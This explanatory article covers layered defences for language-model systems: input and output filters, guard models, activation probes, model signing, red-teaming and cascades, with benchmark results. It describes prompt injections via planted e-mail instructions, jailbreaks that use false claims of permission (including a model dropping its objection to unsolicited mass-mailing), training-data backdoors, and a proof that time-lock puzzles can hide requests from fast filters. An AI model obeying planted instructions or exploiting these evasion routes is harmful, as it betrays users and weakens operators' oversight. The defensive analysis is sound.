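# Layered defences for systems built on large language models: input and output filtering, model signing, red-teaming and anomaly detection

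## The parts of a language-model system and the attacks each defence addresses

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Companies build these models into chat assistants, search tools and agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending an e-mail or changing a file. Defence in depth means protecting such a system with several safeguards, so that one may stop an attack that another has missed. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They also add filters, which check the text going in and coming out, and monitoring, which looks for unusual use. A cryptographic signature on the model's files lets anyone check who signed them and whether they have changed since. Red teams attack the whole system, with its owner's permission, to find attacks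 that the safeguards don't stop.

The US Government Accountability Office's briefing *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concludes that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. How much protection these safeguards provide together depends on where each one sits in the system and which attacks reach it.

### The path of one request

Suppose an assistant can search a company's documents and inbox and send e-mail. An employee asks it to find a supplier's latest offer and confirm the delivery date.

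Model signing applies before the assistant can answer any requests, when the operator loads the model. The model is a set of very large files that often come from another company or a public repository. Software can check the signature and refuse files that have changed since signing or that carry the wrong signer's name. This check does not screen the requests that follow.

The application first combines the employee's request with the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. An input filter, which checks text before the model acts on it, can block the request at this stage. The application then searches the documents and the inbox and adds the passages it finds to the combined prompt. The model therefore receives text from whoever wrote those passages, which for an inbox could be anyone who knows the address. A filter that checks only the employee's request misses the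 retrieved text, so that text needs a separate check.

The model reads all of it as one sequence. It may write an answer or a tool call, a structured piece of text that ordinary code carries out, in this case by sending the e-mail. An output filter checks what the model writes before it reaches a user or another program. The filter has to cover both answers and tool calls, because a filter on the chat window alone would leave the e-mail unchecked. Some operators also attach a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which recommends a minimal set of protections, rates such probes as harder to bypass in many cases than text-only filters, because they are tied to the model's own computation. The result of a tool call comes back to the model as more text, and one request can go through this loop many times.

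Simple permission rules also apply when the model calls a tool. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) prefer fixed rules outside the model wherever a rule can express the required property, such as read-only access by default or human approval for irreversible actions. They hold that text from an untrusted source may supply evidence or a draft but should never authorise an action by itself.

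The last part of the system is the log. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises operators to record enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. An attacker will probably have to refine an attack over several tries, and the failed tool calls can reveal the attack early. Anomaly detection uses this record to flag activity that departs from a measured baseline of normal use. Some of that monitoring can interrupt an exchange in progress, while the rest finds patterns that only show up over days or across accounts.

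A red team attacks the whole system before release. It has to do so again whenever the operator changes the model, a filter or a tool, or when attackers find better methods.

### Five threats

The most familiar threat is a user who wants harmful output. GAO's examples include advice on building weapons or committing crimes, help with self-harm, and deepfakes. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. According to GAO, generative AI cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one.

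In a prompt injection, instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, divert it from its user's or operator's purpose. The attacker is usually someone other than the user. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a technical report from Google DeepMind (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), describes an e-mail assistant that reads a document containing planted instructions and deletes its user's messages. The report distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, from prompt injections, in which a third party is. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead classify attacks by effect, and treat some jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. Classifying by attacker is more useful for choosing defences, because a provider can suspend a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but suspending a user whose assistant obeyed a planted instruction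 would penalise the victim and not affect the attacker.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives both as one stream of tokens and predicts the next, and for that reason David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which attackers slipped commands into fields meant for data. Programmers largely solved it with queries that fix in advance which part is data, so that the database never runs that part as a command. Training a language model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes a successful injection less likely but does not create such a boundary. Prompt injection has also appeared in real attacks. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026)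 reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them.

Leaked secrets are a third threat. The system prompt may contain passwords or confidential business rules, and the document store may hold files that the user has no right to see. These leaks need different remedies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that access rules on the document store do not protect a password written into the system prompt. They recommend assuming that an attacker can probably recover the prompt, and keeping secrets out of it.

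The two remaining threats concern the model itself. The first is that someone may replace or alter the model's files between the developer and the operator. An attacker can do this without changing the main weights, because an adapter, a small add-on file, can alter the model's behaviour, and some model repositories include code that runs as soon as the model loads. The second is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker can plant one during training by slipping malicious documents into the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as few as 250 such documents were enough, whatever the size of the model. A model with a backdoor can pass the standard tests because it behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

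Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list defences by type of attacker and by stage of a model's life. Applied to these five threats, and with some inference where their lists have no entry, the result looks like this:

| Threat | Safety training | Input filter | Output filter | Monitoring | Model signing | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests by users | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
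| Prompt injection | Partly | Partly, if it reads retrieved text | Partly, if it reads tool calls | Partly | No | Partly |
| Leaked secrets | Partly | Partly | Yes for known strings, otherwise partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Replaced or altered model file | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No, if the change comes after the test |
| Backdoor from training | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly, if the team hits on the trigger |

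Red-teaming is rated "partly" only because it finds gaps that someone else must close. Signing can reveal that a model file was changed after it was signed, which no filter can do, but it doesn't help against the other attacks, including a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer signed it. Output filtering addresses the most attacks in the table because it checks results regardless of what caused them. Its one clear success is narrow. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the only defence that never failed was an exact search for the secret in each reply, which requires knowing the secret in advance.

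The evidence behind the table is uneven too. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 on attacks for every one on defence. About 66% dealt with what reaches the model, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. Only 4.7% dealt with agents misusing tools or running code they should not, although this is how a planted instruction can lead to a sent e-mail or a deleted file.

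### Where defence in depth comes from

Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the military phrase "defence in depth" to the First World War in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. In that war, the French and German armies replaced single front lines with deep systems of connected trenches and strong points. During the Second World War, engineers at the Hanford plutonium reactors in Washington State spoke of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor. "Defence in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission used it in a 1965 letter to Congress about civilian reactors.

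Computer security then adopted defence in depth. In February 2000 the US Joint Staff published a brochure on applying it to military networks, with the medieval castle as its model. The Joint Staff warned that repeating the same method on successive barriers may not hold against varied attacks, so the strengths of one safeguard should balance the weaknesses of another. By that standard, two language-model filters trained on the same examples are a poor combination, because they are likely to miss the same attacks.

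A month later the psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known picture in *Human error* (2000), which dealt with accidents in medicine. He argued that after an accident, how the defences failed matters more than who blundered. He compared each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through. Some holes are brief and come from a person's slip. Others are what Reason calls latent conditions, such as an untrustworthy alarm, which can lie dormant for years until something else goes wrong. A filter that nobody has connected to the e-mail tool would be a latent condition.

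Bengio and colleagues use the same picture for AI, with training as the first slice. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model and then trains it to refuse those attacks. The other layers surround this safety training and exist largely because it sometimes fails. Human ratings can be inconsistent or wrong, and nobody can specify the desired behaviour precisely enough to cover every use.

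The Swiss cheese metaphor has a weakness when applied to security, though. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a later study of the metaphor, observes that it directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Hospital accidents happen when the holes chance to line up, whereas an attacker looks for a place where they already do and can try again after each failure. Even without an attacker, holes line up more often than chance would predict when barriers share a way of failing, as AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research, notes in its account of the model. This matters a great deal when calculating how much protection the combined layers provide.

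### Measuring a layer

Most filters and detectors produce a score and act when it exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are attacks. At a threshold of 0.8, the input filter flags 90 of the attacks and misses 10. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests. These false positives are 1% of the harmless requests but more than half of the 189 flagged requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might cut the missed attacks to 3 but raise the false positives to 495. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the operator needs a better filter to reduce both.

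A missed attack may still fail. If the model refuses 6 of the 10 attacks that got past the stricter setting, 4 of the original 100 succeed, and the attack success rate of the whole system is 4%. Most tests of language-model security report this figure, which is easy to misread.

An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. At a 4% success rate per try, ten independent tries would succeed at least once about a third of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), and a real attacker learns from each failure. Bengio and colleagues reported that for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, prompt injections succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. Newer models do far better on some tests. According to Kurakin and colleagues, less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition among human red-teamers succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions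 of Claude. But when they used groups of cooperating AI agents to search for new injections, the attacks succeeded even against models that had looked robust in public tests, and each target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. They tested the Gemini models with the protections outside the model switched off, so the Gemini results don't show how well the full product would resist these attacks.

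Tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Many count an attack as successful if the agent carries out the planted instruction, calls a particular tool or reveals a particular string. Kurakin and colleagues counted any unrelated tool call that the attacker had specified, even a harmless one, because they wanted to know whether a model follows planted instructions at all, not whether it recognises danger. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) objects to using a single figure because it mixes failures of different layers. It instead sorts outcomes by whether the model refuses, partly complies, complies but has its action intercepted by the surrounding software, or complies and succeeds. Two assistants could both score 4% on the usual measure, one because its model ignores planted instructions and the other because a permission rule blocks the e-mails its model tries to send. The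 second assistant would still be vulnerable to attacks that use a harmful action the rule allows.

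## Filters on what enters the model

An input filter can let text through, block it or pass it on for a closer check. The simplest filters are lists of patterns that take almost no compute to run, while the most complex are language models that can add most of a second to every request.

### Rules and statistics

Filtering usually starts with normalisation, which puts the text into a standard form by replacing look-alike characters with ordinary ones, removing invisible characters and undoing common encodings. Without this step, a disguised word may match no rule but still be readable to the model. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, analysed successful attacks from a 2024 competition whose targets combined system instructions, ordinary program code and language-model filters. Maloyan lists normalisation among the effective countermeasures,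 but says that several levels of such heuristic filtering do not solve jailbreaks.

Pattern rules then search the normalised text for particular words or arrangements of characters. They are very fast, and they are easy to audit because they always return the same result for the same text. They work well for strings that an operator can list in advance, but David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

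Adding a language model behind the rules does not necessarily help much. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested one configuration that applied pattern rules and then had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify whatever the rules let through. An automated attacker got a near-complete leak of the system prompt's secrets in round 39, after fewer than 400 attempts, sooner than against any other defence in the test. A plain instruction to keep the secrets lasted until round 49. Each figure comes from one campaign, so their order means little, but the filter didn't hold the attacker up for long.

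A perplexity check needs no list of patterns. A small language model reads the text, and software measures how well that model predicted each token. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, … x_N, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary prose scores low. Strings of apparently random characters, which some automated attack methods produce, can score in the thousands, and the filter blocks anything above its threshold.

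The averaging can hide a short run of unlikely tokens in a long text. Suppose a prompt has 980 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each and 20 strange ones with a probability of 1/10,000 each. Its perplexity is about 23, compared with 20 if all the tokens were ordinary. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the strange part, but it would also flag more harmless product codes, tables and passages in rare languages. Neither method catches an attack in fluent prose, because it consists of likely words.

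### Guard models

A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that classifies text as allowed or not. In a common design, it receives the message and a list of forbidden categories, and answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Software can use the probability the guard assigned to "unsafe" as the score to compare with the threshold.

That score is an unreliable estimate of the chance that a message is harmful. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared confidence with actual accuracy for four older guards and found average gaps of roughly 8 to 18 percentage points, so operators have to choose the threshold by testing it on realistic traffic. In the same comparison, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while WildGuard 7B flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. Aegis 7B did worse than WildGuard on both measures.

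Newer guards do better on clear cases. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to *TRACE* (2026), its developers trained it on 1.19 million examples. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial". Operators can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

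*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filters from 17 developers. Its input test had 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode came first, catching 94.9% of the harmful requests with no false positives, in 0.19 seconds per prompt. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter filter that Meta released in 2025, caught only about 70% when the results are averaged by category. It does seem to raise few false alarms, as *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured a rate of 0.1% on a different set of harmless prompts.

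These numbers come from easy conditions, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, where a filter is most likely to make mistakes. Their 300 harmless prompts are also too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 300.

Scores also depend on whose definition of harm a test uses. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results as F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 100 on one public benchmark and 68.9 on another, where the loose mode did better. Waibl and colleagues found another source of error in their first run. A small Mistral model used as a filter got a suspiciously high score, about 97%, on a test that included prompts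 written by another Mistral model. After the researchers had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores did not change much. They concluded that the filter had been detecting traces of the other Mistral model's writing style.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b checks each text against a written policy that the operator puts in its prompt, and explains its verdict. *TRACE* lists neither custom categories nor explanations for Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard. If a bank decided to stop its assistant giving investment advice, it could add a paragraph to the policy the same day, whereas a guard with fixed categories would need retraining.

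This flexibility takes extra computing time, because the guard processes the policy with every request and reasons before it answers. It also does not improve detection of the standard kinds of harm. The category averages from Waibl and colleagues come to about 89% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *Exstill* (2026), which introduces competing guards, gave the OpenAI model the relevant policy and still found the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard the strongest in its comparison.

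General-purpose models can do the same job if an operator instructs them to act as judges. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful requests, a rate statistically no different from Qwen3Guard's, but it took 0.72 seconds per prompt. A small specialised guard is therefore the better choice for plain requests.

The result reverses when users disguise their requests. On harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, the specialised detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4%, against 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless look-alikes. Waibl and colleagues conclude that such detectors respond to an attack's form rather than its intent. The false-positive rates depend partly on labelling, since an operator who wants to know about anyone experimenting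 with jailbreaks might count many of those flags as correct. Newer and larger general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. The median detection rate across all the filters was 11.6% for one class of obfuscated request.

### Checking documents and tool results

A filter on the user's request does not cover the web pages, files and e-mails that the application fetches later. Running the same guard model over that material would still miss many prompt injections, because a harmful-content classifier checks for dangerous or abusive content, whereas an injection detector checks for instructions that would divert the model from its task. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) distinguishes injections from harmful content, and counts a text as an injection only if it is an attempt to override or redirect the trusted task.

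An instruction to send someone a file contains nothing harmful in itself and is a normal request when it comes from the user, but it may be an attack when it appears in a supplier's document. The application therefore has to track where each passage came from and check outside text, including every tool result, before adding it to the prompt.

Some detectors don't really make this distinction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) varied the wording of the planted instructions. Prompt Guard 2, a detector with 86 million parameters, missed 21.7% of injections with harmful wording and 69.3% of those with harmless wording, while flagging 14.5% of harmless texts. The threshold was only 0.004, so the missed injections had scores close to zero, and no sensible threshold would have caught them. A smaller version flagged only 2.7% of harmless texts but missed at least 90% of each kind of injection.

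Detectors can also flag harmless text. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) discusses over-defence, in which a classifier trained only on injection texts learns to associate the vocabulary of attacks with malicious intent. Such a detector might flag a security bulletin that merely describes prompt injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that position, length and formatting can also mislead a detector if they happen to distinguish the injected passages in the training data. Where a slower language model reviews every flag, each false alarm adds about a second of delay. Better training data reduced the problem for both text classifiers and probes.

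The best dedicated detectors do much better on public test sets. Waibl and colleagues found that, on two collections of injections, PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false positives, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with 14.4% false positives. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. The researchers had asked those models to look for harm, which is a different task from detecting injection, and they acknowledge that a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

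### Prompt-injection results for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, contains the most detailed recent figures from a developer. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes on tool results before the model acts on them. The tests below compare the model with and without these safeguards. In the browsing test, the safeguards also included a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

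| Test | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, without safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
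| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer tests and 10 in the browsing test. The safeguards blocked most of the coding attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the stronger attacker still got through at least once in nearly every scenario. Anthropic considers that attacker's advantage unrealistic, because it was trained on the test scenarios.

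Anthropic's input filter against cyberattacks also affected the coding results, because it sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. With the stronger attacker, the filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, including every attack that succeeded without the probes. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. The filter had made a different kind of attack easier, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

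The system card compares Fable 5.1 with other developers' models on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks people had devised in public competitions. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The conditions differed, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection probes but with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, and the others through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included. The benchmark also reuses attacks made for other models, and Google DeepMind's experiments with groups of attacking agents, described in the previous section, showed that a model can do much worse against attacks designed for it.

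### Wording, identity and computing power

A trained classifier is harder to evade than a list of phrases because it can recognise wordings that were not in its training data. But it learns from a finite sample of attacks, and attackers can choose new wording afterwards. In the Prompt Guard 2 test, milder wording more than tripled the share of missed injections. Collecting more examples can reduce the number of missed attacks but not eliminate them, because there is no limit to the number of possible phrasings.

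Filters also fail when the right decision depends on facts that are not in the text. A security tester with permission to attack a network and a criminal who falsely claims permission can send exactly the same message, so no text classifier can tell them apart, however well its developers train it.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, examines prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on the computers where attackers ran them. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding, so a perplexity check would have had little to catch. In many cases, an unsupported claim to own the target equipment was enough to get a model to comply. Presenting the work as an authorised security exercise or splitting a task across several sessions also often worked. In one log, a model objected to a mass-mailing project because the recipients had not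 signed up for it, but withdrew its objection after the operator claimed they were former users.

Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection, which is somewhat broader than its evidence supports. The logs come from attackers who failed to cover their tracks, and they cannot show how often safeguards stop or deter such people. They also do not separate the effect of input filters from that of the models' own refusals. They do show that false claims of permission work across several products. Providers can address this only by checking identity outside the conversation. Anthropic, for instance, vets life-science organisations before it relaxes its biology safeguards for them.

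A third limit comes from computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Innocent prompts vary a great deal, so that there are many possible ones.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model it protects.
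- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that their maker can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

The puzzle in the proof asks for the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. For example, let r be 2, t be 10 and n be 77, which is 7 × 11. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, to reach the answer, 16. Knowing the primes allows a shortcut, which starts by computing (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The full exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2⁴ is 16. With large primes and a large t, the shortcut is still quick, but the repeated squaring takes as long as the puzzle's maker intended.

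The proof uses a puzzle of this kind to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks statistically like an innocent one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. A filter with as much time as the model could solve it too, but Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would cost about as much as the model, and that someone would then have to make sure it was safe. They prove related results for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. They also show, under a weaker assumption, that even a filter with far more computing time fails if the model shares a secret with the attacker, as a model with a backdoor might.

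The theorem rules out a guarantee that a fast, separate filter will catch every harmful prompt for every possible model. It establishes that models exist for which fast filtering fails. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned into real attacks before, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. The proof gives no failure rate for any filter in use, and filters can still catch ordinary attacks. It also does not cover rules that limit what the model can do, or a probe that reads the protected model's activations, since the model has by then done the heavy computation itself.

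### Whether an imperfect filter is worth having

David C reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection in December 2025, on practical grounds. A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that operators can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and should distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

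The software developer Simon Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is still worthwhile because no security measure is perfect. The fix for SQL injection always works when programmers apply it correctly, and he argues that if it worked only 99% of the time, no online service with a database would be safe.

Such a filter can make attacks take more effort, though Willison is right that it is not a fix. David C's own advice includes ways to make injection harder. In the Fable 5.1 results, averaged over all scenarios, the stronger coding attacker needed about 1.8 attempts for each success without the probes and 7.8 with them. Outside a test, an attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and each extra attempt gives the operator another chance to notice.

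How much an input filter helps depends on how much effort each attempt takes the attacker. Someone who needs a new account after each blocked jailbreak is slowed down by every failure. Prompt injection by e-mail takes much less effort per attempt because, as Anthropic points out, the attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. If the attacker varied the wording and a filter caught 99% of those messages, about ten would still reach an assistant.

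## Filters on what the model writes

A few lines of ordinary code are enough to catch a known password in a model's answer. Deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes a trained classifier, which can be expensive to run on every answer.

### Exact checks

The simplest check searches each reply for a known secret, such as an access token, and withholds any reply that contains it.

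Code can also validate the format of the output. Suppose the assistant that confirms deliveries passes a supplier number, a date and a quantity to the ordering software. The application can require exactly those three fields, look up the number in the supplier database, and reject a quantity that isn't a positive whole number. These checks block a planted instruction that the model copied from an e-mail, but a wrong date in the right format still passes.

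Tool calls need a further check on their arguments, which are the values the model fills in, such as an e-mail's recipient and text. This works best when the permitted values come from somewhere the model cannot change. The application could take the supplier's address from its own records and refuse to send the confirmation anywhere else. It could also limit file access to one folder or cap the size of a payment. The check has to run after the model writes the call and before the tool carries it out. It controls an e-mail's recipient better than its contents. A planted instruction could still get the assistant to send the supplier a competitor's prices, because the supplier is an approved recipient.

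### Known secrets under repeated attack

The best evidence for exact checks comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 comparison of nine configurations. The researchers put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned off the model's built-in safety filters. An automated attacker running on the same model sent ten attacks per round and adapted them to the replies.

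The input filter and the plain instruction both failed within 50 rounds. Marking the user's text as data worked until round 84, ranking the system prompt above the user's text worked until round 247, and placing the security rules at both ends of the prompt worked until round 277. None of these three defences had a near-complete leak in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much safer than they were. The exact filter did not leak in any of the 500 rounds, either alone or combined with all the other defences.

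The researchers ran each of these two configurations three times for 500 rounds and again found no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks each would come to 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. Judging by the scores, these leaks were fragments of the instructions or the assistant's name, and none contained a secret.

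The perfect record partly follows from how the researchers counted leaks. The filter blocks replies that contain strings from the system prompt, and the scoring program also looks for such strings, so it would have missed most leaks that got past the filter. The researchers acknowledge that encoded or reworded secrets can escape both. They give no figure for harmless replies that the filter blocked, and most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. The case for checking for known strings outside the model is still sound, because the result of the search doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack was.

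The researchers attribute this to the filter having only three secrets to look for, even though there are unlimited ways to ask for them. Harmful content is harder to filter because nobody can list every dangerous answer in advance, and a dangerous answer may share most of its words with a textbook. A filter for harmful content therefore has to rely on estimates and a threshold, so it will block some harmless answers and miss some harmful ones.

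### Judging an answer together with its request

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It generates training examples for them from a written "constitution" that sets out what the filters should allow and forbid. The 2025 version had an input filter for the request and a separate output filter that read only the answer, as the model wrote it, and could stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and required about 23% more computing.

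Checking requests and answers separately left a gap, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the request. "Yes, 40 grams is enough" is cooking advice after a question about flour, but could be dangerous after a question about a poison. The output filter checked only the answer. The input filter checked the request before the model had written anything, and some harmful requests are hard to recognise until the model begins to answer. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past both filters for these reasons.

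Such attacks tend to make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% when the researchers applied two of the attacks. That makes the model much less useful to an attacker who wants reliable technical help. But because the two attacks differed in how much they reduced accuracy, the researchers thought someone could find one that reduced it less.

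Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the model's answer together with the request. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer so far after each batch of tokens, in the context of the whole conversation. The system stores its work on earlier text so that it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every batch. The researchers found that their existing input filter could do the classifier's job without special training.

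In red-teaming, serious jailbreaks got past the exchange classifier about half as often per attempt as they got past the old pair of filters. The classifier cost about 50% more to run because a larger model, adapted from Claude Haiku 3.5, read both the requests and the answers, whereas a small model had previously read the answers.

### A cheap filter in front of a costly one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so checking all of them with the larger classifier wastes computing power. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate and costlier one. The average cost per exchange is

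C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the larger one, and e is the share of exchanges that the cheap classifier escalates.

The lightweight classifier can have a high false-positive rate because a flag leads to another check, not a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. At that threshold, it escalated about 10% of traffic, all of which would have been refused if it had been the only filter.

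The smaller classifier needs a low threshold because the larger one checks only what the smaller one flags. If the smaller classifier flagged 98% of attacks and the larger one recognised 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93% (0.98 × 0.95), and improving the larger classifier could raise that to 98% at most.

In Anthropic's cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one. The formula then gives

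C = 0.33c₂ + 0.10 × c₂ = 0.43c₂

so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the larger classifier on everything. Together with newer models and more efficient software, it made the safeguards 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier.

The first classifier now accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute (0.33 ÷ 0.43), so escalating less traffic would not have saved much more. Even with no escalation, compute would only have fallen to 0.33c₂. A large further saving required a first check that used almost no compute.

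### Reading the model's activations

A probe comes close to that. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe can use them without a second model reading the text.

Let ψₜ be the activations from all the layers at token t, joined into one long list. A linear probe turns them into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

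pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

W contains one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, b, to get the logit, zₜ. Training sets the weights and the constant. With only three activations of 2, 1 and 0.5, weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and b = −1, the logit would be 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 2. The logit can be any number, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability. A logit of −4 becomes 0.02, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88.

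Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the computation required with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe that gives a new score at every token has a weakness, though. One odd token can push the logit up for a moment, and in a live system a single false alarm is enough to stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logit over the latest 16 tokens:

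mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

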